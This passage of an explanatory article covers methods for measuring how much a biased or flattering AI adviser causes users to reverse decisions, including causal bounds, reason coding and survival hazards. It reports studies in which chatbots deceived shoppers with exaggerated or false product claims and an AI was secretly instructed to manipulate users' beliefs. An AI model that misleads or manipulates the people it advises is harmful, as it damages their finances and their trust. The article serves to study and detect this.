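Researchers get a better comparison when a provider releases a new version in some places before others. Suppose a more flattering assistant reaches Scotland in March and England in September. Between the winter and the spring, the share of new savers who switch within 90 days rises from 18% to 25% in Scotland and from 17% to 21% in England. Subtracting England's 4-point rise from Scotland's 7-point rise leaves 3 points as the estimated effect of the new version. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, assumes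 that switching would have risen equally in both places without the new version. This is more plausible if the two switching rates moved together in earlier years, and less plausible if, for example, a Scottish bank cut its interest rates in April.

Researchers can also look at a decision that the assistant never discussed, such as the choice of a phone contract. If the assistant's users also changed their phone contracts more often than non-users, they may be people who switch a lot. If they changed only their savings plans more often, that explanation is less likely, although they may still have differed from non-users in how closely they watched their savings.

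## How much of the difference can be blamed on exploitation?

Suppose a researcher randomly assigns 1,000 savers to the suspect assistant and 1,000 to an unbiased adviser. Within 90 days, 24% of the first group switch plans, compared with 18% of the second, the baseline estimated earlier. The excess is 6 percentage points, or 60 people. Dividing it by the reversal rate after the suspect advice gives the *excess share*:

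(r₁ − r₀) / r₁ = (0.24 − 0.18) / 0.24 = 0.25

Here r₁ is the rate after the suspect advice and r₀ is the rate after unbiased advice. Given these two rates, the assistant caused at least a quarter of the 240 switches and could have caused all of them, so we can't conclude that the other 180 would have happened anyway.

### Why a quarter is the minimum

The 60 is a net figure. The assistant may cause some savers to switch and keep others from switching, and the comparison measures only the difference between those two numbers. The table shows the two extremes for a thousand savers.

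| What the saver would do | Fewest switches caused | Most switches caused |
|---|---|---|
| Switch after either kind of advice | 180 | 0 |
| Switch only after the suspect advice | 60 | 240 |
| Switch only after unbiased advice | 0 | 180 |
| Switch after neither | 760 | 580 |

In both columns, 240 people switch after the suspect advice and 180 switch after unbiased advice. Nobody can observe which row a saver belongs to.

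Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give the general formula. When researchers assign people at random, the share of reversals that the advice caused lies in this range:

max(0, r₁ − r₀) / r₁ ≤ share caused ≤ min(r₁, 1 − r₀) / r₁

Anyone the advice caused to switch must be among both the 24% who switched after it and the 82% who would have stayed after unbiased advice. The smaller figure is 24%, so the upper limit on the share of switches the advice caused is 0.24/0.24, or 100%. This limit falls below 100% only if the two reversal rates add up to more than 100%. If 70% switched after the advice and 50% would have switched after unbiased advice, for example, the advice would have caused between 29% and 71% of the switches.

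Tian and Pearl published these limits without a proof. According to *Probabilities of Causation with Nonbinary Treatment and Effect* (2022), Li and Pearl later proved that the limits are tight, which means nobody can narrow them without more data or assumptions.

One such assumption is that the suspect advice never prevents a reversal. Tian and Pearl show that the share caused then equals the excess share, so it would be exactly 25% here. This is often reasonable for a poison, which rarely saves anyone's life, but it is doubtful for flattery. A saver who believes that she chose brilliantly may never check her fees. If the assistant keeps a share L of all savers from switching, the formula becomes:

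share caused = (r₁ − r₀ + L) / r₁

If L is 2%, the assistant caused a third of the switches, and if L is 6%, it caused half. *Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024) develops ways to estimate an exact share but warns that the assumptions behind such estimates may not hold in practice.

The 100% limit is implausible too. After unbiased advice, 180 people would have switched. The assistant could have caused all 240 switches only if it also stopped every one of those 180 from switching, but some of them lost their jobs and needed the money. If 50 people would have switched whatever the advice because their circumstances changed, the assistant caused at most 190 of the 240 switches, or 79%.

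The gap between the limits matters if a saver sues. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often held a defendant responsible only if the exposed group's rate was more than double the comparison group's. Above that point, the minimum share of cases caused by the exposure exceeds 50%, so the exposure more probably than not caused any given case. The savers' rate is only a third higher, so every claim would fail this test, even if the assistant had caused most of the switches.

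### When two effects cancel out

Suppose exploitation causes 60 reversals and prevents 60 others. With a baseline of 180, the assistant's users make 180 − 60 + 60 = 180 switches. There are no excess reversals, although the assistant has changed what 120 people did. Its flattery might have led some people to choose a plan they disliked and soon left. Others might have been so pleased with their choice that they stopped looking at their statements.

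When both rates are 18%, the formula gives a range from 0% to 100%. Finding no excess therefore shows only that the assistant provoked as many people as it locked in, apart from chance. That number could be anywhere from 0 to 180.

*Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) shows that researchers can narrow the range by dividing people into groups according to measured characteristics. Suppose that half of the savers have never invested before. Among these beginners, 24% switch after the suspect advice and 12% after unbiased advice. Among experienced savers, 12% switch after the suspect advice and 24% after unbiased advice. The overall rates are still 18% in both arms, but the assistant must have caused at least 60 switches among 500 beginners and prevented at least 60 among 500 experienced savers. The minimum share of switches caused by the suspect advice therefore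 rises from zero to 60 out of 180, or a third.

This works only if the researcher has measured something that distinguishes the people who are provoked from those who are locked in. She should also choose the groups before seeing the results, because if she tries enough groupings, some will show opposite effects by chance.

Data on people who choose their own adviser can also help. Tian and Pearl illustrate this with an invented drug. In an experiment, 1.6% of patients die with the drug and 1.4% without it, so the excess share is 12.5%. Outside the experiment, 2 of 1,000 patients who chose the drug died, as did 28 of 1,000 who avoided it. The experiment implies that 28 of these 2,000 people (1.4%) would have died if none had taken the drug. The 28 deaths among those who avoided it already account for that number, so nobody who chose the drug would have died without it, and the drug caused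 both deaths among its users.

The same reasoning could show that people who choose a flattering assistant would rarely have switched after unbiased advice. In that case, the assistant would have caused a larger share of their switches than the experiment suggests. The calculation requires both datasets to come from the same population, and small errors in the rates can change the result considerably.

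### Switches that come sooner

Advice can also affect when people reverse a decision. *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (Greenland and Robins, 1988) gives an example with the same proportions as the savings study. Among soldiers exposed to radiation from a nuclear test, 24 develop leukaemia within 20 years, compared with the 18 expected without the radiation.

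The radiation may have caused six cases and had no effect on the other 18, or it may have made all 24 occur five years sooner. Suppose six of the 24 cases came in the last five years of the 20-year period. Under the second possibility, those six would have occurred after the period ended if there had been no radiation, while the other 18 would still have occurred within it. The excess share is a quarter under both possibilities, but under the second the radiation contributed to all 24 illnesses without preventing any.

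Suppose the assistant makes every switch happen three weeks sooner, and 60 of the 240 switches fall in the last three weeks of the study. The other 180 people would still have switched within 90 days after unbiased advice, so only the 60 switches are exploitation-driven under the definition used here. Tian and Pearl's exact figure of 25% likewise concerns whether people switched within the period, not how many switched earlier than they otherwise would have.

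Whether an earlier reversal is a harm depends on the decision. A person who develops leukaemia five years sooner loses five years of health, but a saver who leaves an unsuitable plan three weeks sooner may save money. Researchers should therefore report any change in timing separately from the excess number of reversals.

The excess can also disappear if the study lasts long enough. Greenland and Robins give the extreme example of people born in 1860 who caught rabies. Rabies killed them, but they would all have died within 120 years of infection anyway, so there were no excess deaths over that period. If nearly everyone changes savings plans at least once in 20 years, a 20-year study would find almost no excess reversals, even if advice drove thousands of people out of their plans in the first month.

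Greenland and Robins also discuss an American proposal to pay every exposed patient a fraction of full compensation, since nobody can tell whose illness the exposure caused. If each of the 240 savers lost £100 by switching, a payment based on the excess share would be £25 each, or £6,000 in total. That total is right if the assistant caused 60 of the switches, but if it caused all 240, the savers are owed £24,000.

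### Returns in the shopping experiment

In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, buyers returned 64% of their purchases after talking to the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and 23% after talking to the one trained on ratings that took a simulated outcome into account. The excess is 41 percentage points, so the excess share is 0.41/0.64, which is also 64%. The upper limit is 100%.

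So if the second chatbot gave unbiased advice and the two groups of buyers were alike, the first chatbot caused at least 64% of its buyers' returns, but both assumptions are doubtful.

The researchers assigned people to chatbots at random, but only those who chose to buy something could return it. A truthful chatbot may tell a shopper that no television in the shop has the resolution she needs, so she buys nothing, while an untruthful one may sell her a television. Buyers may therefore have differed between chatbots in how cautious they were or how hard their requirements were to meet. The return rates also leave out any bad purchases that honest advice prevented.

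Liang and colleagues don't report how many people in each group bought something, but their other results limit how much this could matter. They gave each participant a score of 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying an item that didn't meet the requirement, and between 0 and 1 for buying one that did, depending on whether a cheaper suitable item was available. A buyer's squared score is at most 1, and a non-buyer's is 0. The average squared score therefore can't exceed the share of people who bought something. It equals the square of the average plus the square of the standard deviation:

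First chatbot: (−0.16)² + 0.87² ≈ 0.78

Second chatbot: 0.43² + 0.60² ≈ 0.54

At least 78% of the first group and 54% of the second must therefore have bought something. If the return rates are shares of buyers, 50% to 64% of everyone in the first group returned an item, compared with 12.5% to 23% in the second. The excess share among everyone assigned is then 54% to 80%. The estimate is less precise without the purchase figures, but their absence can't account for the difference.

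It is harder to know how biased the second chatbot was. Its training reduced false claims but didn't remove every reason to mislead. In one conversation with a simulated customer, a different model trained in a similar way recommended a $950 dishwasher as the only one with adjustable racks, although a $770 one also had them. A buyer who later learned only that the $950 dishwasher did have adjustable racks would have no reason to return it. The second chatbot's return rate could therefore be low partly because some buyers never discovered that its advice was bad.

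Because the researchers told every buyer the truth within minutes, return rates would probably be lower in an ordinary shop, where some people never notice a missing feature. This doesn't necessarily change the excess share. If return rates halved in both groups, they would be 32% and 11.5%, and the excess share would still be 64%. But some returns have nothing to do with a missing feature. If those made up 10 percentage points of each group's rate and stayed the same while the rest halved, the rates would be 37% and 16.5%, and the excess share would fall to 55%.

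The chatbots were also simple by current standards. Both were versions of Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024. Participants chose from a few fixed questions and read replies written in advance. A newer assistant that adapts to each shopper could make fewer factual mistakes and still be more persuasive when it misleads, so the 64% figure is not a good estimate for today's products.

### Bias or incompetence

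The chatbot trained on immediate ratings may also have been less competent. Liang and colleagues tested both training methods on general questions unrelated to shopping. On tasks that measure how often a model makes things up, where higher scores are better, the model trained on immediate ratings averaged 0.43 and the other averaged 0.50. General factual errors could therefore explain some of the extra returns. However, the researchers report that the chatbot's errors in shopping advice tended to favour the products, as it exaggerated good features and left out bad ones.

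In the earlier model of savers, an unbiased adviser who recommends an unsuitable plan to 15% of savers has a reversal rate of 18%. If she did so for 30% of savers, the rate would be 24%, which would account for the whole excess. She would still be unbiased if her mistakes didn't favor anyone's interests and she told savers that she was right only 70% of the time. A researcher who compares a suspect assistant with a much more competent adviser can therefore mistake incompetence for exploitation.

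She can separate them by adding an arm in which the assistant errs as often as the suspect one but in no particular direction. For example, she could take a neutral version of the AI and randomly replace some of its recommendations until 30% of savers receive an unsuitable one. The replacements should be no more likely to pay a commission than the originals, and the mistakes should cost savers about as much as the suspect assistant's.

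Suppose 22% of savers in this arm switch. Four of the 6 percentage points then come from more mistakes, and two from the direction of the mistakes and the way the assistant argues for them. The minimum share of switches we can blame on direction and argument falls from 25% to 2/24, or about 8%. If the new arm also had a rate of 24%, no excess would be left to blame on exploitation, although provoked and prevented switches could still be cancelling each other out.

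This arm includes deliberately bad advice, so it is suitable only for experiments with imaginary choices or small sums that the researcher provides. Errors that mostly favour one side don't prove exploitation. An AI might favour a large bank's plans because its training data mentioned that bank most often.

### Telling people about the hidden incentive

Another way to look for exploitation is to tell people about the adviser's hidden incentive and see who changes their view. A saver who chose a plan for its low fees has less reason to reconsider when she learns of a commission than one who chose it because she trusted the adviser's praise.

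In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such disclosures during a conversation. They had 488 Americans ask an AI for advice on topics such as privacy or overwork, after secretly instructing it to steer people toward a harmful view. Participants rated how true a related statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. After the AI's third reply, about half of them, chosen at random, saw a notice that the AI could be manipulative. Labels then marked the manipulative messages, and these participants could open the labels to read about the tactic and the hidden incentive.

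People's beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points toward the AI's goal without the disclosures and 3.3 points with them, a 78% reduction. The experiment can't show how much of the original movement exploitation caused, because both groups talked to the same manipulative AI and no group had an honest adviser. A warning that a chatbot could be manipulative may make people discount everything it tells them, including good reasons, so the 78% reduction isn't necessarily the share caused by exploitation.

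Adding an arm with an honest adviser, again with and without a warning, would show how much of the reduction comes from distrust alone. Suppose the honest adviser moved people's beliefs by 10 points without a warning and by 4 points with one. The warning would then have removed 6 points of movement that exploitation didn't cause. Subtracting those 6 points from the 12 in the experiment would leave 6 points as the estimated effect of exposing the manipulation itself.

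The distrust seems to have extended to other AI assistants. At the end of the study, the researchers told everyone what the AI's hidden incentive had been. Among people who had seen no earlier disclosures, agreement that AI assistants in general are honest about what they are trying to do fell from 5.03 out of 7 before the conversation to 4.52 afterwards. These people had learned about only one AI, which the researchers had set up to mislead them.

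This final disclosure is closer to the test a researcher would want for the savers, because it came after people had formed a view. In the group without earlier disclosures, people's average intention to act on at least some of the advice fell from 4.24 to 3.63 out of 7. However, the researchers didn't ask participants to rate the original statement again, so the results don't show whose beliefs would have moved back. The average also doesn't show how many people changed their intentions, since a small fall among many people can produce the same figure as a large fall among a few.

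A better test for the savers would give the suspect assistant and an honest adviser the same commission, but let it influence only the suspect assistant's advice. The researcher could then truthfully tell a random half of each group about the commission and ask everyone whether they would still choose the same plan. Suppose the results were as follows:

| Adviser | Would now choose differently, not told | Would now choose differently, told | Difference |
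|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect assistant | 12% | 30% | 18 points |
| Honest adviser | 10% | 22% | 12 points |

Learning of a commission would by itself account for 12 points, which leaves 6 points for the assistant's conduct. These figures are based on what people say they would do, and fewer would probably switch in practice.

Even this test can't identify which individuals were exploited. A saver who changes her mind may be punishing the assistant for a commission that had no effect on her original choice. A saver who keeps her plan may have been exploited but feel committed to it. Smith and colleagues cite earlier research in which disclosing a conflict of interest made people feel more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. In their own study, people who saw the disclosures still showed no resistance in about 40% of their messages.

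The disclosures also relied on labels of each reply's purpose, which came from the AI's own plan for that reply. Outsiders would not normally see this plan. When two of the researchers tried to label 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately, and a language model's labels barely matched theirs. A researcher studying a commercial assistant may therefore need the provider's records of commissions and instructions to make reliable disclosures.

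### How many people a study needs

Detecting the difference between 18% and 24% takes about 720 people in each arm, as noted earlier. That figure comes from an approximate formula:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [r₁(1 − r₁) + r₀(1 − r₀)] / (r₁ − r₀)²

Here n is the number of people in each arm. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With the savers' rates, this gives 7.84 × 0.33 / 0.0036 ≈ 720. Because the difference is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the number of people needed. To also distinguish the suspect assistant's 24% from a rate of 20% in an equally error-prone arm, a researcher would need about 1,680 people in each arm.

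Smith and colleagues calculated that they needed only 130 people per group because they planned for a difference of 0.35 standard deviations in belief ratings. The difference between 18% and 24% is smaller, at about 0.15 standard deviations of a yes-or-no outcome. Measuring beliefs can therefore greatly reduce the number of people a study needs, but a change in belief is not the same as a reversed decision.

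Detecting an excess also takes far fewer people than measuring the excess share precisely. With 720 savers in each arm and observed rates of 24% and 18%, the 95% confidence interval for the excess share runs from about 8% to 39%. Narrowing it to 25% plus or minus 5 percentage points would take roughly 6,700 savers per arm. Larger samples reduce only the uncertainty due to chance. Even if a trial with a million savers in each arm again found rates of 24% and 18%, the share of switches caused by the assistant could still be anywhere from 25% to 100%.

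## Can people's stated reasons separate the causes?

A trial can show that the assistant caused some of the 240 switches, but not which ones. A researcher could ask the savers why they switched, since they may know, or think they know. To count their answers, she sorts them into *reason codes*, categories based on what a person said or on records. For example, the answer "I lost my job" would go under changed circumstances, and so would a bank record showing that a saver's wages had stopped.

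### From an answer to a code

The researcher can ask an open question, such as "What led you to switch plans?", or offer a fixed list of reasons. A list makes answers easy to compare, but it can also distort them. A saver who had never thought about pressure may tick "I felt pressured" because it is listed, and one whose real reason is missing has to pick the closest option. Open questions avoid both problems, but many people give answers too short to classify. It is reasonable to ask the open question first and then show the list in random order. Any question about whether the assistant misled people should come last, because it suggests an answer.

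A short list for the savers could follow the causes of reversal described earlier, with two additions for cases that don't fit any of them:

| Reason code | A typical answer | Records that could support it |
|---|---|---|
| Torn | "There was never much between the two plans." | Nearly equal ratings of both plans before the choice |
| Learned something | "The fees were higher than I'd realised." | A visit to the fee page just before the switch |
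| Circumstances changed | "I lost my job." | Wages that stopped arriving |
| Enthusiasm faded | "I can't remember why I was so keen." | A fall in confidence without any news |
| New advice | "My brother-in-law talked me out of it." | A later conversation with another adviser |
| Felt exploited | "It kept telling me how clever I was." | Flattery or false urgency in the first conversation |
| Never decided | "I didn't mean to sign up for that." | An accidental click or a missed payment |
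| Unclear | "It just wasn't for me." | None |

The sixth code describes what the saver felt, which may differ from what happened to her. All the codes concern what triggered the reversal, but the first decision may have been flawed for a different reason. A researcher who has the original conversations can therefore add a second code. Someone who hasn't seen the saver's answer reads the conversation and records whether the assistant gave relevant reasons, made an honest mistake or exploited her haste or vanity. If the saver says she learned about a fee, and the conversation shows the assistant hurrying her past the fee table, the researcher learns much more from the two codes together than from her answer alone.

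Many people have several reasons, and the rule for coding them can determine the result. Suppose 24 of the 240 savers mention only flattery or pressure, and another 36 mention one of these along with another reason. If the coder records one reason per person and always gives exploitation priority, she assigns that code to 60 people (25%). If she always gives the other reason priority, she assigns it to only 24 (10%). It is safer to record every reason, ask each saver which one mattered most, and choose the coding rule before reading any answers.

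The coders should not know which adviser a saver had, since a coder who suspects the assistant may find exploitation in an ambiguous complaint. Two people should also code each answer separately. Their raw agreement can mislead when a code is rare, however. If each coder assigned "felt exploited" to a random 10% of answers, they would still agree on 0.1² + 0.9² = 82% of them. Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

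κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Coders who agreed on 90% of the answers would have a kappa of (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.44, which is modest. Even a high kappa doesn't prove that the coders are right, because both may assume that anyone who complains about fees was misled.

### Regretted actions in 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* applied a rule of this kind in a search of about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The four researchers, two of them from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, first used a small language model to filter out about 93% of the conversations as irrelevant. A larger model then rated the remaining 110,233 for several risks, including the risk that a user was handing value-laden decisions over to the AI. Where it rated a risk as moderate or severe, it also checked for signs that the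 harm had happened.

For actions, the model's instructions set two conditions. The user must have taken a specific action because of the AI's guidance, framing or influence. The user must also express regret or resentment, or recognise that the action didn't reflect their own judgment or values. Someone who sends a message the AI drafted and then blames it for damaging a relationship meets both conditions. So does someone who regrets relying on the AI at all.

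Under the instructions, the model must answer "unknown" if a user regrets an action but the link to the AI is unclear. The instructions also exclude failed technical advice, actions taken before the conversation, wrongdoing that the user chose knowingly, and choices in which the user weighed the AI's suggestions against their own judgment.

The model detected regretted actions, which the paper calls "actualized action distortion", in about 270 conversations (0.018%). In one group of around 50, people had sent AI-written or AI-coached messages to romantic interests, former partners or relatives, and then said things like "it wasn't me". These are statements of regret, and the study didn't count how many people undid what they had done.

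The researchers call the figure a probable lower bound. A user may act on the AI's advice, regret it a week later and never return to say so. The model also analysed each conversation separately, so it could not link advice in one with regret in another. Some people never recognise the harm. In a further 0.048% of conversations, the model found signs that users had adopted or deepened a false belief because of the AI, and most of these users expressed continued belief rather than regret.

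A lower bound also requires that few of the 270 cases are false alarms, and this is less certain. About 13,000 conversations had a moderate or severe risk of the user handing over actions. The 270 cases are about 2% of those, so a model that wrongly flagged one in fifty would have produced the entire count. The researchers refined this part of the instructions on a handful of real examples. They argue that a model prone to false alarms would have produced many more detections, which is reasonable but doesn't measure the error rate. They tested the risk ratings more thoroughly. The model matched a human's rating exactly in 74% of 350 cases and came within one step on a four-step scale in 96%. Only one person labelled the cases, so we don't know how often two people would have agreed.

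The rule finds cases where people regret an action and blame the AI, which only partly overlap with cases where an AI exploited someone's judgment. If a man sends a sensible apology that the AI drafted, gets an angry reply and blames the AI, his case could count even if the advice was unbiased. The rule would miss a saver whom the assistant flattered into a plan but who later complains only about its fees.

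Users' ratings would not fill the gap. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, those with a moderate or severe risk received better ratings than average. Conversations with regretted actions were rated much worse than average, but those in which users had adopted false beliefs were rated better. A company that relied on ratings could therefore notice the regretted actions but mistake the conversations with false beliefs for good service. However, the people who leave ratings may differ from other users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a less risky reply.

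### Why people drop life insurance

Insurance companies have long faced a similar puzzle. *Lapse-based insurance* (Gottlieb and Smetters, 2021) reports that most individual life insurance policies *lapse*, meaning that the customer stops paying and the cover ends. A critic might conclude that salespeople are talking customers into policies they don't want.

Gottlieb and Smetters conducted two surveys with a large insurer. Forgetting to pay accounted for 37.8% of recent lapses and an unexpected need for cash for 15.4%, according to the study's abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *Lapses in insurance payments* (2021) reproduces. Someone who forgets a payment hasn't changed her mind, so more than a third of these lapses were not reversals and belong under "never decided" in the list above.

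These answers don't show that the insurers did nothing wrong, however. New buyers put their own chance of lapsing well below the insurer's actual lapse rate. The study also reports that customers who lapse subsidise those who keep paying. An insurer could therefore profit from buyers' overconfidence without its salespeople saying anything false. A customer who later answers "I forgot" would be telling the truth about why her cover ended, but her answer couldn't show whether the seller had exploited her overconfidence when she bought it.

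Another approach is to infer the reasons from changes in people's lives. Fang and Kung (2012), in *Why Do Life Insurance Policyholders Lapse?*, considered changes in income, health and the *bequest motive*, the wish to leave money to someone. For relatively young policyholders, changes in income and health mattered more than changes in the bequest motive. The bequest motive became more important as people aged, perhaps because the children the policy was meant to protect no longer needed the money.

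The later journal version, *Why do life insurance policyholders lapse?* (2021), estimated its model with data from the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans. In its simulations, a large fraction of lapses came from influences unrelated to income, health or bequests. The 2012 version found that such influences mattered less as policyholders aged.

This leftover category could include forgetfulness, choice noise and regret about a pushy salesperson, and the model can't separate them. It also can't show with certainty which named category applies to any individual. A woman whose income fell in March may have let her policy lapse in April because she couldn't afford it, or because she forgot. A researcher could ask her in a survey, but her answer would depend on her memory, which the model doesn't rely on. Neither method identifies exploitation, so comparisons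 of how long people keep policies from different kinds of seller also need caution.

### Amazon Prime's unintended members

Companies often ask departing customers why they are leaving, and in one case the answers became evidence in court. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sued Amazon over its paid membership, Prime. The FTC alleged that Amazon had enrolled tens of millions of people without their knowledge or consent and had made cancelling difficult.

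*Order* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2025) describes a checkout page with an orange button labelled "Get FREE Same-Day Delivery". A customer who clicked it joined Amazon Prime, even if she never completed her purchase. To continue without joining, she had to click a link that began "No thanks". The order notes that Amazon's cancellation surveys showed many unintentional sign-ups, and that an internal document called the problem "an unspoken cancer". But several employees testified that only a small number of customers had joined by accident, and the court treated the company's understanding of the problem as disputed.

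The surveys and the testimony could both be accurate. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 new members join by accident and 40 of them cancel, while 160 of the other 950 cancel for other reasons. Accidental members would make up 20% of the people who cancel but only 5% of everyone who joined. The other ten accidental members, who never notice the charge, would not appear in the survey. A cancellation survey can therefore exaggerate how common a problem is among all customers and still miss some of the people it harms most.

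In September 2025, Amazon settled the case for $2.5 billion, which the FTC says includes $1.5 billion in refunds. Amazon neither admitted nor denied the allegations, apart from specific findings in the order. The court's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalty Judgment* (2025) based refund eligibility mainly on what customers did rather than what they said. Customers who had joined through one of the disputed pages qualified for an automatic refund of up to $51 if they had used no more than three Prime benefits in any 12-month period after enrolling. Those who had used up to ten could claim a refund by confirming on a form that they had joined unintentionally or had tried and failed to cancel.

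Low use is a plausible sign of an accidental membership, since a person who doesn't know that she has joined is unlikely to watch the films. But people who join deliberately and then lose interest also use few benefits, and people who join by accident may receive fast delivery repeatedly without realising that they are paying for it.

The limit also depended on how much money was left to pay out. If refunds came to less than $1 billion after the claims process, the order required Amazon to raise the limit for automatic refunds one benefit at a time until refunds reached that amount. According to the FTC, a revised order has since set the limit at 20 benefits, removed the need for a form and raised the maximum refund to $200. Amazon had paid more than $845 million by September 2026. Raising the limit didn't change how many people had joined by accident, so the number of refunds is a poor estimate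 of that number.

### When people are wrong about their reasons

An honest answer can still be mistaken. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson describe shoppers who judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the researchers asked. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people often explain their behaviour with a plausible theory because they can't observe the real cause. Likewise, a saver whom the assistant hurried may sincerely give the interest rate as her reason.

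People can give reasons for choices they didn't make. In a 2005 experiment on *choice blindness*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps, and many of those who didn't notice gave reasons for preferring the face in front of them.

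These experiments involved small choices made quickly. A couple who spent months deciding on a mortgage probably know more about their reasons. A job loss is also easy to remember and check. Reason codes should therefore be more reliable for changed circumstances than for the effects of flattery or haste, which people may not notice even at the time.

People may also blame themselves for following bad advice. Neuroscience News' *Ignoring Your Better Judgment Increases Regret and Self-Blame* summarises five experiments by Woolley and Sah, with about 3,200 participants. People chose between two lotteries, one of which had clearly better prizes. Some first heard an adviser who knew no more than they did recommend the worse one. In four of the experiments, participants then received the lowest prize, 10 cents.

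People who had followed a poor recommendation felt more responsible for the result than people who had chosen without advice. According to Woolley and Sah, those who followed it thought more about the better choice they could have made, which made them feel that the outcome had been under their control. The effect didn't occur when people rejected the poor recommendation, or when they followed one that matched their own judgment. The experiments compared people with an adviser to people without one, so they don't establish that people blame themselves more than they blame the adviser.

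The result still matters for coding. A saver who doubted a plan but gave in to the assistant may later say "I should have known better". A coder could easily classify this as learning, although it may be a sign of pressure.

People can also wrongly blame pressure for a decision they regret. A saver whose fund has lost money may find it comforting to say that the assistant pressured her, and a possible refund would give her another reason to say so. For example, Amazon's claim form offered money to people who confirmed that they had joined by accident. Most of them may have been telling the truth, but researchers should account for the incentive when interpreting such answers.

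People can't report exploitation they don't know about. A saver may leave a plan because of its fees without learning that the assistant earned a commission for recommending it. A saver who is pleased with the plan and never switches has no reversal to explain, so nobody asks for her reasons.

### Correcting the count for coding errors

Suppose that coders assign "felt exploited" to 6% of reversals. To estimate the true share, a researcher needs to know how often they make each kind of mistake. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that they code correctly, and *specificity* is the share of all other cases that they correctly leave out. If π is the true share, the coded share should be:

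coded share = (sensitivity × π) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

The first part is the true cases they catch, and the second is the false alarms. Solving for π gives:

π = (coded share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%, the true share is:

(0.06 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.55 ≈ 1.8%

So out of a thousand reversals, about 18 are true cases. The coders catch 11 of them and miss seven, but they also apply the code to 49 of the other 982, so most of the 60 reversals given the code are false positives.

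The corrected share depends more on specificity than on sensitivity, because false alarms come from the much larger group. If specificity were 99% instead of 95%, the corrected share would rise from 1.8% to about 8.5%, and at 94% it would be zero. Raising sensitivity from 60% to 80% would only lower the share from 1.8% to 1.3%.

Chance adds further uncertainty. Among 240 switches, 6% is about 14 people, and the 95% confidence interval for the coded share is roughly 3% to 9%. After correction for the coders' errors, the true share could be from zero to about 7%, even if the researcher knew their error rates exactly.

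She could estimate those error rates by having experts investigate a sample of reversals using conversations, bank records and interviews, although the experts can also be wrong. Specificity is easier to check in the comparison arm, where savers had unbiased advice. If 5% of the people who switched in that arm are coded as "felt exploited", those codes are false alarms, unless someone else exploited those savers.

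### Comparing reasons between arms

The comparison arm also makes it possible to see which reasons account for the excess. Suppose that coders sort the trial's 240 switches after the suspect assistant's advice and 180 after unbiased advice, using only four codes and making errors at the rates above:

| Reason code | Suspect assistant | Unbiased adviser | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned something | 112 | 57 | 55 |
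| Circumstances changed | 48 | 48 | 0 |
| Torn | 66 | 66 | 0 |
| Felt exploited | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Total | 240 | 180 | 60 |

Of the 60 excess switches, 55 appear under "learned something" and only five under "felt exploited". The savers in the larger group did learn something, but an unbiased adviser would have given more of them that information before they chose.

This explains why the corrected share of 1.8% is so much lower than the trial's minimum of 25%. The 60% sensitivity described how well coders recognised savers who felt exploited, but most of the savers whose switches the assistant caused never felt that way. Suppose the assistant caused exactly 60 switches and prevented none. Coders would then identify about 5.4 of them before rounding, a sensitivity of 9%. Using 9% instead of 60% in the formula gives a corrected share of 0.01 / 0.04, or 25%. The correction works in both cases,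 but 1.8% is the share of savers who felt exploited and 25% is the share whose switches the assistant caused.

The pattern of reasons is still useful. Equal numbers under "circumstances changed" make it unlikely that the suspect assistant's users just had worse luck with their jobs. If most of the excess comes from people who mention fees, the researcher also knows where to look for the fault. But an honest, less competent adviser could produce the same pattern by explaining fees badly. To tell incompetence from exploitation, coders would need to read the original conversations and check whether the assistant left out the fees on every plan or mainly on the ones that paid it a commission.

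## What does the timing of reversals reveal?

Savers can be wrong about why they switched plans, but their accounts record the date. If different causes make people switch at different times, these dates may show what caused the switches, even for savers who never give a reason.

Researchers describe timing with the *hazard*, the chance of reversing in the next day or week among people who have not yet reversed. The table shows 1,000 invented savers over four weeks. Some are *lost to follow-up*, meaning the researcher loses contact with them and can't tell whether they switch later. For simplicity, each week's losses happen at the end of the week.

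| Week | Savers who could still switch | Switched | Lost to follow-up | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 40 | 160 | 4.0% |
| 2 | 800 | 40 | 160 | 5.0% |
| 3 | 600 | 15 | 85 | 2.5% |
| 4 | 500 | 10 | 0 | 2.0% |

Each hazard is the number of people who switched divided by the number who could have. Forty people switched in each of the first two weeks, but the hazard rose because fewer savers remained in the second. To find the share who switch within four weeks, the researcher multiplies the weekly chances of staying:

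0.96 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.98 ≈ 0.87

So about 13% of savers switch. Dividing the 105 observed switches by 1,000 gives only 10.5%, because it counts the 405 lost savers as never switching. The 13% estimate assumes they switched at the same rate as everyone else, so it is still too low if dissatisfied savers are the ones who drop out. When people drop out throughout the week, researchers often count each of them as half a person for that week, which makes the first hazard 40/920, or 4.3%.

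### The shape each cause predicts

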